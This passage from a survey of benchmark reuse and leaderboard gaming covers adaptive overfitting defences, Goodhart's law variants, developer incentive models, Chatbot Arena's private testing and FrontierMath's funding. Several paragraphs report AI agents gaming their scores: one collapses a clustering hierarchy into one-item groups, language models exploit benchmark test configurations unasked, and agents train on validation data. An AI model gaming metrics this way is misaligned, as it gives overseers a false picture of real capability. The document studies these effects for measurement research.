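Blum and Hardt simulated a version of this attack under the rules of Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions. Kaggle computes its public leaderboard on one part of the test set and uses the rest for the final ranking. In the simulation, 4,000 of the 12,000 answers decided the public scores. The committee's public score rose quickly with more submissions, while its accuracy on the other 8,000 answers stayed near one half. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, but Blum and Hardt prove that the attack works with any rounding finer than about $1/\sqrt n$, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 items.

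Statisticians knew long before leaderboards existed that using the same data to choose a model and to test it can produce false findings. In 1983 David Freedman simulated an analyst who picks the most promising variables from a dataset of pure noise and then fits a model to the same data. The model showed statistically significant relationships.

### Telling entrants less

If feedback does the damage, an organiser can limit the damage by giving less of it. Blum and Hardt's Ladder does this with a simple rule:

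1. The organiser chooses a step size, such as one point, and records each team's best posted score.
2. When a team submits a system, the organiser scores it privately.
3. If the new score beats the team's posted score by more than the step, the organiser posts it, rounded to the nearest step.
4. Otherwise, the organiser shows the team its old score again.

Suppose a team has 76% on the board. If it submits a system that scores 76.8%, it learns only that it has not gained a full point. If its next system scores 77.4%, the board shows 77%. The guessing attack fails because most guesses give the attacker no information.

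The proof counts histories. With a step size of $\eta$, a posted score can rise only about $1/\eta$ times, so a list of when it rose and to what value describes everything the team ever learned. That list is short, so few systems could have come out of the process, and the guarantee for systems chosen in advance can cover them all. With a suitable step size, the posted score stays close to the true accuracy of the team's best system so far, with an error of order

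$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

The number of submissions appears only inside the logarithm, whereas on an ordinary leaderboard the possible error grows with $\sqrt k$. But the constants in the bound are large. With 10,000 items, 1,000 submissions, the best step size and a 5% risk, Blum and Hardt's theorem guarantees an error of no more than about 16 points, which is worse than the 10 points that the majority vote produces on an ordinary leaderboard. The Ladder's advantage appears in long contests. After a million submissions its guarantee rises only to about 19 points, while a majority vote of a million guessers could score close to 100% on an ordinary leaderboard.

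In practice the method does much better than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt also wrote a version that sets its own step size and posts a new score only if the gain exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two systems. They describe this test as primarily heuristic. Under their attack, this version kept the bias within the range expected from chance. They then re-ran a real Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions, and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle had. The contest had little overfitting to prevent, but it showed another weakness of leaderboards. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the entries in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from the leader.

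Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can reduce the error below order $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, even for systems chosen in advance. That leaves a gap between this square root and the Ladder's cube root. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) narrows the gap with a modified algorithm, and shows that any further improvement would also advance a more general problem on which theorists have been stuck. The Ladder also has a more practical weakness. If one participant opens many accounts and pools what they learn, the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015).

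In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a different method, the reusable holdout. An analyst can do anything with the training data, but must send every question about the holdout through an algorithm called Thresholdout. When the analyst asks how accurate a new model is, Thresholdout compares the model's accuracy on the two sets. It uses a threshold of, say, one point, plus some random noise. If the gap is smaller than this, Thresholdout returns the training figure, so the analyst learns only that the holdout figure is close to it. If the gap is larger, the model has overfitted the training data, and Thresholdout returns the holdout figure plus noise. Each time it returns a holdout figure, it uses up one unit of a fixed budget $B$, and it stops answering once the budget is gone.

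The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group of people without exposing any individual. Here, test items take the place of people. If no answer depends much on any single item, nothing the analyst builds from the answers can depend much on it either. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) points out that the user doesn't need to understand any of this, because the method looks the same to them as an ordinary holdout.

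Dwork and colleagues' guarantee is stronger than the Ladder's in one respect. To answer $m$ questions accurately, the holdout needs roughly $\sqrt B$ times as many items as it would if the questions were chosen in advance, where $B$ is the number of questions allowed to reveal overfitting. An analyst who rarely overfits can therefore ask a number of questions exponential in the size of the holdout. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can use a holdout of $n$ items to answer many more than $n^2$ questions accurately when an adversary bases each question on earlier answers. Thresholdout avoids this limit by restricting only the number of questions that reveal overfitting, and the Ladder avoids it by not estimating the scores of submissions that fail to improve.

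### Why practice falls short of the worst case

Few benchmarks use either method, and developers have tested on the popular ones far more than a thousand times. Their scores should mean very little by the worst-case arithmetic. Yet *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, which covers more than a hundred Kaggle contests, found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Models have also mostly kept their rankings on newly collected items, even where their scores dropped. Researchers have proposed several explanations, most of which combine a theorem with a claim about how people or models behave, and the behavioural claim is usually the weaker part.

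Blum and Hardt suggested one themselves. If researchers use a test set only to check whether a new system clearly beats the previous best, and ignore everything else about the score, they are in effect following the Ladder, and its guarantee would apply to them. The theorem is proven, but nobody has shown that researchers are this disciplined, and they are tempted to learn more from a published table of scores.

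Another explanation needs no assumption about behaviour. The guessing attack exploits yes/no items, where reversing a wrong answer always makes it right. With ten possible answers, knowing that one is wrong still leaves nine. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that with $m$ classes the worst possible inflation is of order

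$$\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{k}{mn}},\ \frac{k}{n}\right\}$$

up to logarithmic factors, compared with $\sqrt{k/n}$ for two classes. This may have protected image benchmarks with ten or a thousand categories. It offers much less to a benchmark with four-option questions, and nothing to one that asks for a yes or a no.

Real systems also resemble each other far more than random guessers do. Two guessers disagree on half of the items, so each one's score carries new information about the answer key. Two good image classifiers tend to fail on the same pictures, so the choice of test pictures shifts their scores in the same way, and comparing them reveals little. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) proves that such similarity lengthens a test set's useful life and confirms that image classifiers of the time were highly similar. It leaves open why they were so similar and whether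 models in other fields are too. Similarity still leaves room for progress, since two models that agree on 85% of pictures may differ by up to 15 points in accuracy.

The most recent explanation is that good ideas in machine learning can be described briefly. A team may have looked at hundreds of scores but might have kept only "a bigger network, a different optimiser, larger batches". If another expert could rebuild the system from that one line, the system can't contain much information about the test set. This was hard to test on people, who can't forget what they have seen. AI agents can start afresh, so *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested the explanation on them.

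In their set-up, an agent called the explorer, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus, improved a model over up to several hundred rounds, seeing only its score on a validation set (the reused test). A second agent read the record and summarised the winning strategy in a note of at most 32 tokens, or word fragments. A third agent, which had the training data but no access to the validation set or the explorer's code, built a model from that note. Across eight tasks, including image recognition and language modelling, the third agent came within 5% of the explorer's result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. Without a note, it only matched the explorer's first attempt.

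Bertran and colleagues made sure the experiment could have produced the opposite result by giving explorers the validation data and telling them to maximise the score by any means. Many of these explorers trained on the validation items. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data, and in all 38 cases a fresh agent with a 128-token note failed to reproduce the gain. This test also raised false alarms at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints.

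As a proof, the result is weaker than it looks. For a note of $B$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $|V|$, the error bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(B+1)\ln|V|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

and for 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 10,000 items, that comes to about 14 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, because it counts every string of gibberish as a possible strategy. It also covers only the rebuilt model, not the original. And if Claude had already seen the validation items in its own training data, information could have reached the third agent without passing through the note.

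They got much tighter guarantees by limiting the feedback instead. In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best, a one-bit version of the Ladder. With at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible histories leading to the last improvement, few enough to give useful margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points on the five classification tasks. On all eight tasks, the explorer did as well as it had with exact scores. This suggests that much of the precision on an ordinary leaderboard, which an attacker needs, is of little use to the people or agents trying to climb it.

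These were single runs of an agent, and a community that uses one test set for ten years might still accumulate small errors. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, looked for such errors in a setting designed to produce them, where an AI proposes changes to a system and the changes are kept or rejected based on a test score. In each run, a small language model worked on a program that classifies land by its forest cover, proposing up to eight changes per round for 200 rounds. The test set had 2,000 items, and a separate set of 50,000 was used to check whether the changes really helped.

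A rule that always kept the highest-scoring change adopted about 390 changes over 30 runs, and 75 of them (about 19%) brought no real improvement. For another common search method, the share was 20.7%. Even so, the final programs under the highest-score rule were better by 7.04 points on average, and the reused test overstated the gain by only 0.43 points.

Under Sun and colleagues' own rule, the proposer learns only which change won, if any, and adopting a change requires stronger evidence as the number of possible histories grows. Runs under this rule adopted about three changes each, none of them useless, and ended with a 7.02-point gain. A cruder rule, which divided a 5% risk evenly among all 1,600 possible comparisons and made no allowance for adaptivity, also adopted no useless changes, but it improved the program by only 2.35 points. So the experiment doesn't show how much of the trouble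 came from adaptivity and how much from luck over many comparisons.

### Choosing by an imperfect score

Even a perfectly guarded test set has a problem when people use it to choose. Write a system's score as the sum of its ability and an error:

$$M=G+\xi$$

where $M$ is the score, $G$ the ability and $\xi$ the error, each measured from the average of the field. If ability and error are independent and follow bell curves, the expected ability of a system with score $m$ is

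$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid M=m]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}\,m$$

When the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. A system chosen because it leads the field by 4 points then has an expected true lead of 2 points, and the rest is luck. If systems differ a lot and the test is precise, the fraction is close to 1. If all the candidates are equally good, as the twenty chatbot prompts were, the fraction is 0 and the winner's whole lead is luck.

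This effect distorts the level of the scores. As long as every system's error has the same variance, the formula shrinks all the leads by the same proportion and keeps the ranking the same, so picking the top scorer is still the best choice available. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of intelligent agents, calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat and recommends using Bayes' rule, which is what the formula does. The correction requires knowing the size of the error, and it fails if the errors are not this well behaved.

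### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms, of which luck is the mildest. They call it regressional Goodhart and say it is unavoidable, because any inexact measure diverges from its goal among the highest scorers. The 4-point lead that was really 2 points is an example.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system beyond the range in which the score and the goal were correlated. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that had to improve a program for sorting items into a hierarchy of groups. Its score depended partly on how alike the items in each group were. The agent found it could raise the score by allowing ever more groups, until the deeper levels of the hierarchy collapsed into groups of one item, which were perfectly uniform but useless. Among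 ordinary hierarchies, more uniform groups probably were better. The engineers limited the number of levels and added another measure of usability, but in 15 runs the agent never met all three of their criteria at once. No Bayesian correction would have helped, because nobody had data from the region where the correlation no longer held.

In causal Goodhart, someone changes something that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so an automatic judge may learn to reward length. A developer who trains a chatbot against that judge gets longer answers that are no more informative. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who drills pupils in general test-taking skills. Scores rise on two different tests, but the results are less consistent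 with each other about who is good at what.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims, which can be a company that wants a high rank more than an accurate one, or a piece of software. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set this mechanism aside because the models it studied were too weak for it. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) later reported that leading language models, when asked to search for programs that score well on a benchmark, exploited its particular test configurations, even though the instructions didn't invite them to cheat.

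In practice the mechanisms overlap, and it is rarely possible to tell the cause from the symptoms. Companies have found that search engines tuned for a single ranking metric can do worse on clicks, reading time and resistance to spam, according to *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025). Any of the four mechanisms could produce that result. The cause matters because adding test items reduces the regressional effect when it comes from chance, but does not fix a metric that rewards groups of one.

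### When extreme scores come from extreme errors

The formula for choosing by score assumed bell-curve errors. Under that assumption, harder selection always yields better systems, though their ability rises more slowly than their scores. With other kinds of error, harder selection can fail to improve the result. Suppose that systems' abilities average 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that the test measures them exactly, except that one system in a thousand triggers a scoring fault that adds 30 points. Someone who picks the best of 20 systems will almost certainly avoid the fault and get a system with an ability of about 59%. Someone who picks the best of 10,000 will find about ten faulty scores at the top of the list. The winner will score about 88% but have an ability of about 58%, slightly lower than the best of 20, even though the search was 500 times larger and included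 a system with an ability of 69%.

Mathematicians describe such errors by their tails. A quantity has a light tail if extreme values are vanishingly rare, as with people's heights, and a heavy tail if they occur occasionally, as with wealth. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the tail of the error determines whether optimising a measure too hard is merely useless for the goal (the weak form of the law) or harmful to it (the strong form). That result assumes that error is independent of ability. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption. The table summarises both papers' results for someone who accepts only systems that score above a threshold and keeps raising it.

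| Ability | Error | What happens to the accepted systems |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy tail | Light tail | They keep getting better, and the score stays informative |
| Light tail | Light tail | They keep getting better, but the score says less and less about which is best |
| Light tail | Heavy tail, unrelated to ability | Their ability stops improving |
| Light tail | Heavy tail, largest where ability is low | Their ability falls towards the minimum |

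If both tails are heavy, the outcome depends on which is heavier.

In the second row, which Majka and El-Mhamdi call the benign case, the accepted systems' level of ability keeps improving as the bar $m$ rises, but their scores stop ranking them reliably. With bell-curve distributions, the correlation between score and ability among these systems shrinks in proportion to $1/m$. A leaderboard in this state would still drive progress, but the ranking of its top entries would be close to arbitrary.

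The last row rests on a constructed example, which shows that the relation between ability and error can matter as much as the size of the error. In this example, weaker systems tend to have larger errors, and the expected ability of the accepted systems falls in proportion to $1/m^{b-1}$, where a larger $b$ means a lighter tail. If $b$ is 3, doubling the bar $m$ cuts expected ability to a quarter. A lighter tail makes the decline faster, which is the reverse of what happens when error and ability are independent.

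This theory separates two kinds of benchmark error. Sampling error over thousands of right-or-wrong items has a light tail, so on its own it belongs in the benign row. Few ordinary systems benefit from scoring faults, leaked answers or exploitable metrics, but these flaws can add dozens of points to a score, so they behave more like the heavy-tailed rows. They may also help weak systems most, since strong ones have less to gain. A search will seldom find a system that benefits from these flaws if it tries only a few, but it probably will if it tries thousands.

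It is hard to say how far anyone can optimise before this happens. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can find the breaking point in advance, so developers of general-purpose AI need a fixed limit on how hard they optimise. They consider the harmful case the plausible default because the conditions for the milder cases seem narrow to them. The theorems don't establish that the harmful case is the default. They describe what happens as the bar rises without limit, whereas a benchmark score stops at 100%, and they take the shape of the error as given. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave it to future work to measure which real tasks have heavy-tailed errors.

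## Competition for rank: models of incentives and leaderboard data

A company competing on a public leaderboard can spend its training budget on making its model more capable in general, or on material that resembles the test and helps with little else. The second option can make the model's score overstate its general ability. The company's choice depends on what a higher rank is worth, what the extra points cost and what its rivals are doing. This makes the benchmark a contest in which the designer sets the rules and developers respond to them. Several papers from 2026 analyse this contest with tools from economics and voting theory.

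### A race that never settles

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, treat benchmarking as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond. The designer announces how the test will work. Each developer has a model with a fixed general capability $\theta_i$, which rival developers know but the designer does not, and chooses an amount $e_i$ of test-specific training. The score rises with both, and the developer's payoff is

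$$U_i=R_{\mathrm{rank}(i)}-c(e_i)$$

where $R$ is the reward for the model's rank and $c$ is the cost of the training. Because capability is fixed, the game can't show whether a contest drives real progress. It addresses a narrower question. Will the developers' choices settle into a Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing course alone, and will the leaderboard then rank the models by capability?

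Suppose model A would score 80% and model B 78% without any special training. First place is worth $1 million more than second, and B's developer could pass 80% by spending $200,000 on such training. It does, and A's developer responds with special training of its own. Each keeps raising its spending to retake the lead until staying ahead would cost B's developer more than first place is worth, so it stops spending. A's developer then has no reason to spend either, but if it stops, B's developer can take first place cheaply again, so no pair of budgets is stable.

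If overtaking cost $2 million, neither developer would spend anything, and the ranking would be correct. Chen and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of the game has these two properties, provided that ties go to the stronger model. An equilibrium exists only if, at every rank, overtaking the next model up costs at least as much as the higher rank is worth. Otherwise the contest never settles, and the leaderboard may show B in first place when someone consults it.

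Very little training can be enough for one model to overtake another. Chen and colleagues trained five sizes of Qwen2.5, an openly downloadable model, on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. They estimate from the resulting curves that 18 training steps, of eight examples each, would change the ranking. The problem is worst where models have similar scores, as on saturated benchmarks and on new ones so hard that every model scores near the bottom. It also gets worse when most of the reward goes to first place.

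According to the paper's abstract, current benchmarks produce games without a Nash equilibrium, but the proof covers only pure strategies, in which each developer picks a definite amount of training. Such contests may still have equilibria in which developers randomise, and a weaker model would then sometimes finish first. The proof also assumes that a stronger model's advantage does not shrink as the target score rises. Chen and colleagues checked this within a single family of models, using size as a stand-in for capability. In their analysis, giving every model the same preparation before the test would make overtaking require enough extra training to restore the equilibrium.

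### What makes a good target

While Chen and colleagues' designer wants a correct ranking, the designer in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) wants the contest to push developers towards useful work, and decides how much each test item should count. The paper adapts a 1991 principal–agent model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which an employer decides how to pay an employee who has several duties when some are easier to measure than others.

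Take a single item with weight $v$ in the final score. Four quantities matter:

- $w$ is the value to society of better performance on the item.
- $x$ is its improvability, meaning how far performance rises for each unit of weight.
- $s$ is the variance of the score from sources such as luck in a training run.
- $r$ is the developer's aversion to risk.

A developer that balances its score against its costs will improve the item by $xv$. The designer then chooses the weight that maximises the social value of this improvement, minus the cost of the effort and the burden of the risk:

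$$wxv-\tfrac12xv^2-\tfrac12rsv^2\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad v^*=\frac{x}{x+rs}\,w$$

If two items are equally valuable, with $w=1$ and $r=1$, the one that is easy to improve and precisely measured ($x=4$, $s=1$) should get a weight of 0.8. The one that is hard to improve and noisy ($x=1$, $s=4$) should get 0.2, whereas a plain average would weight them equally.

With many items, the formula becomes $v^*=(M+r\Sigma)^{-1}Mw$, where the matrix $M$ records which items improve together and $\Sigma$ records the noise. The formula can give most of the weight to an item that has no value in itself. Suppose the same training improves two items equally, but only the first has any value, and their scores have independent noise with variances of 4 and 0.1. If $r=1$, the first item's value is 1 and every entry of $M$ is 1, the valuable item gets a weight of about 0.02 and the worthless one about 0.89. Developers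 are rewarded more reliably for work on the less noisy item, and that work improves the valuable item too.

A benchmark that is a good target in this sense can be a poor measure. An item on which no developer can currently improve gets zero weight when considered on its own, because rewarding it changes nothing. But a failure that nobody can fix may be the most important result for a hospital deciding whether to use a system.

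Haupt and colleagues applied their three criteria to OLMES, a collection of multiple-choice benchmarks that includes MMLU. To assess social value, they used a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they wanted AI to take over or help with, and a language model matched the test items to kinds of work. Only 6% of the matches, weighted by strength, were to activities where workers welcomed AI both to take over and to help. In a sample of 317 items, each of the 52 mathematics items ranked below at least one general-knowledge item on the workers' criteria.

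For half of the items, the cheapest way to improve performance was fine-tuning on example answers. For 14%, it was pretraining, the long first stage of training on a huge body of text, and improving performance on those items cost a median of 29 times as much. A plain average may therefore steer developers towards quick fixes. HellaSwag, a benchmark whose wrong answers are designed to look plausible, was about three times as noisy as MMLU after allowing for difficulty.

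These results depend heavily on whose wishes count. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that the survey leaves out consumers, students and scientists, and mathematics might do much better if scientists were included. The cost and noise estimates come from models with 4 billion and 410 million parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. The paper also does not calculate a full set of weights for OLMES.

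### Datasets as voters

Most language-model leaderboards combine many tests, so the designer must choose a rule for combining them. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) treat this process as an election in which each dataset is a voter that ranks the models and the leaderboard is the result. A developer who deliberately contaminates a model's training data with a dataset's test items moves the model up that dataset's ranking without changing the order of its rivals. This corresponds to what election theorists call shift bribery, which means paying a voter to move one candidate up the ballot.

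Gordienko and colleagues compare four rules for ranking models. The plain average and the median use the scores themselves. Mean win rate is the share of rivals a model beats on each dataset, averaged over the datasets. Pairwise majority ranks a model first if it matches or beats each rival on at least half the datasets.

Suppose three models take five tests, and C's developer wants first place.

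| Model | Algebra | History | Law | Medicine | Physics | Average | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 79 | 81 | 78 | 80 | 80.0 | 100% |
| B | 80 | 77 | 79 | 76 | 78 | 78.0 | 50% |
| C | 30 | 75 | 77 | 74 | 76 | 66.4 | 0% |

The developer trains C on the algebra items, and its algebra score rises to 100. C's average is now 80.4, which puts it first. Under mean win rate, C beats both rivals on only one of the five tests, so it has 20% and A still has 90%. Training on three tests brings C to 60% and A down to 70%, and C takes the lead, by 80% to 60%, only after training on a fourth. Under the median or pairwise majority, C must train on three tests to come first. One test was enough to change the average because C's low algebra score left it 70 points to gain, whereas mean win rate counts a win by 18 points the same as a win by one.

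Gordienko and colleagues did the same calculation for two real leaderboards, taking each model in turn as the one to promote. The table gives the number of datasets the median model would have to train on to reach first place.

| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 16 | 13 |
| Median | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
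| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Mean win rate is clearly the hardest rule to rig for a typical model, which is far from first place. Developers are most tempted to rig the ranking when their models are near the top, where the rules differ less. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, training on five tasks or fewer would be enough to move 0.98% of the models (about 44) into first place under the average, compared with 0.49% (about 22) under mean win rate and 0.33% (about 15) under pairwise majority. On MMLU, three of the 22 models could reach first place under the average with training on five subjects or fewer. Only one could under mean win rate, and it must be the leader, which needs no extra training.

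The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Training on a dataset raises the model's score there to 100%.
- It has no effect on the model's other scores, so there is no spillover.
- Rival developers do nothing.
- Every dataset costs the same to train on.

Gordienko and colleagues say their assumptions favour the cheating developer, since leaked items may help only partly and can harm performance elsewhere. But practice on one MMLU subject may also help with the others, because they all use the same four-option format. First place would then require fewer subjects than the table indicates.

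The paper also proves that, under mean win rate, finding the set of datasets that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. This offers little protection in practice, because Gordienko and colleagues found the exact answers for both leaderboards with standard software, and a cheating developer could do the same.

### When a third model changes the order of two others

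One weakness of mean win rate is that a model's score depends on which other models are in the table. Suppose P beats Q on three datasets and Q beats P on two, so P leads 60% to 40%. A third model, R, then joins the table, coming last on the three datasets that P wins and between Q and P on the other two. P still has 60%, but Q now has 70% and takes first place, even though neither model has changed.

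Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt wrote about this kind of problem in *Inherent trade-offs between diversity and stability in multi-task benchmarks* (2024). According to Gordienko and colleagues, they illustrate the trade-off with Arrow's theorem, which shows that in elections with three or more candidates, no rule for combining voters' rankings can always respect unanimous preferences, avoid giving one voter all the power, and order each pair of candidates only by how the voters rank those two. In the example, R could change the result only because the datasets disagreed about P and Q. If they had all ranked the models alike, the order would have been stable, but one dataset would have given the same ranking as five.

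HELM, a suite of benchmarks from Stanford, first ranked models by mean win rate because its tests had different scoring scales. Its 2025 version, HELM Capabilities, switched to an average score, partly because win rates depend on which models are in the comparison. Under pairwise majority, the result for any two models doesn't depend on the others, but the results can form a cycle, with P beating Q, Q beating R and R beating P.

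Q's developer might also have submitted R on purpose. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) tested a similar trick on a leaderboard built from people's votes between pairs of models. For each model, the study added ten copies of whichever other model helped it most. Models usually gained one to seven places, but one rose from 19th to 4th.

### Private entries on Chatbot Arena

The best-known leaderboard of this type is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points is expected to win about 64% of the votes between them. Because visitors can ask anything, the test seems hard to memorise.

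In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million Arena contests and found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model and published only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions there shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. The researchers disclosed that several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

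To measure the advantage, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The paper also reports a simulation, but it gives the effect as about 100 points from testing ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing twenty in another.

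Arena replied that the simulation relied on an arbitrary figure for how much versions vary, and that the two copies' margins of error overlapped. It estimated that a company testing 50 versions would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would disappear as new votes came in. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), Chris Hays and colleagues support part of Arena's argument, noting that developers have less to gain from entering extra models when there are many votes.

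Even if the 17-point gap was luck, as the overlapping margins allow, a company that publishes only its highest score still benefits from the winner's curse, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. With margins as wide as the copies', about 21 points either way, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 20 points too high on average, though new votes would correct this.

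They don't remove the advantage of choosing among versions that really differ. Arena regards this as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is reasonable if the version voters prefer is also better in other ways, but Llama 4 showed that it may not be. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). According to Branford and Kraft's *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

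Singh and colleagues also tested what a developer could gain by training on Arena data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data and compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
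| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions judged by a language model, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the live leaderboard. The objection is fair regarding the size of the gain. But Singh and colleagues also found that 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January 2025, so past Arena data reveals some of the requests used in later testing.

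The two sides also disagreed about who gets these data. Arena said the paper undercounted open models, which by Arena's figures made up 40.9% of the total. The paper puts fully open-source models at 8.9% and models whose weights anyone can download at 29.7%, or 38.6% together. They differ more over access to private testing. Singh and colleagues call it an undisclosed privilege of a few companies and found no academic laboratory using it. Arena says it published its policy in March 2024 and lets any developer take part, and that large companies test more models because they build more. Even with equal access, a company with 27 versions to test would still have an advantage over one with fewer.

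Willison thought Arena's first response missed the main point. If companies can enter dozens of models and keep quiet about the low scores, Willison wrote, the Arena is "very actively incentivizing models to game the system". The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow companies to test several versions privately. To correct for lucky scores from private testing, Arena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after its release. It also gives developers conversation data from private tests to help them improve their models. The votes that measure a model therefore also help its developer raise the next score.

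### Does competition make models alike?

If every developer trains for the same leaderboard, their models might all end up with the same strengths. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) distinguish two ways this could happen. Models could reach similar overall levels, or they could have similar profiles, meaning they are relatively good and bad at the same things.

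In Raman and colleagues' game, each developer divides its investment among capabilities such as coding and mathematics, and its reward is its expected win rate against rivals. A slightly better model earns a slightly larger reward, without the jumps in payoff that keep Chen and colleagues' contest from reaching an equilibrium. An equilibrium exists if returns on investment diminish fast enough. Developers that are equally good at turning money into each capability can then end up with identical models. If one developer is four times as productive at coding and the other at mathematics, each may invest only in its strength. But Raman and colleagues also construct a case where developers with very different methods arrive at almost the same capabilities, so the theory allows both specialization and convergence.

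For evidence, they used Arena scores for 422 models from 59 organisations, covering March 2024 to September 2026. They compared each developer's best model across eight categories, after adjusting for overall strength and category difficulty. The developers' profiles of relative strengths were about as similar as they would be if those strengths had been shuffled at random among developers. But in 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer stayed above or below expectation in every quarter. Cohere's models, for example, did better at creative writing than expected from their overall strength.

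Overall scores did converge between July 2024 and September 2026, as the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53% and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. A developer's next release also tended to improve more in categories where the developer was further behind the leader, gaining about 4.8 more points for every additional 10 points behind. Some of this extra gain could be noise, since an unluckily low score tends to be followed by a higher one, but Raman and colleagues' checks suggest that noise doesn't explain all of it.

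Use has also spread out across developers. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, the effective number of developers rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. The effective number is how many developers with equal shares of the traffic would produce the same level of concentration.

These findings count against the fear that leaderboards make models interchangeable, though the profiles did become less pronounced towards the end of the period. They don't rule out the monoculture of methods that Koch and Peterson criticize, since models built in much the same way can still differ in what they do best. Raman and colleagues also don't claim that leaderboards caused any of these changes. The convergence in scores may partly be an effect of the test, if visitors find it harder to tell two good answers apart. In either case, Chen and colleagues expect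 the race for rank to be least stable when the top models have similar scores, because a smaller gap takes less effort to close.

### Who pays for the questions

Developers can also influence a benchmark by paying for its creation. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, explain why benchmark makers may need the money. As models improve, only very hard questions still separate them, and few experts can write those. Suppose a new set of questions would cost $300,000 and be worth a total of $1 million to the people who rely on the scores. A benchmark company that can collect only a fifth of that would take in $200,000, so it wouldn't commission the questions. A large AI developer might pay for them, because it can use the questions to guide its research and the score to advertise its product.

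OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems made by the research organisation Epoch AI. The public learned this only around December 2024, when OpenAI used the benchmark to advertise a new model, o3. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the organisation approached several possible funders before OpenAI commissioned 300 problems. OpenAI owns them and can see the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50.

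Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the FrontierMath material, and that a separate set of problems would allow independent testing. He also admitted that Epoch AI should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership, above all with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. Most of them had believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI's staff said the company had not used any FrontierMath data to guide o3's development.

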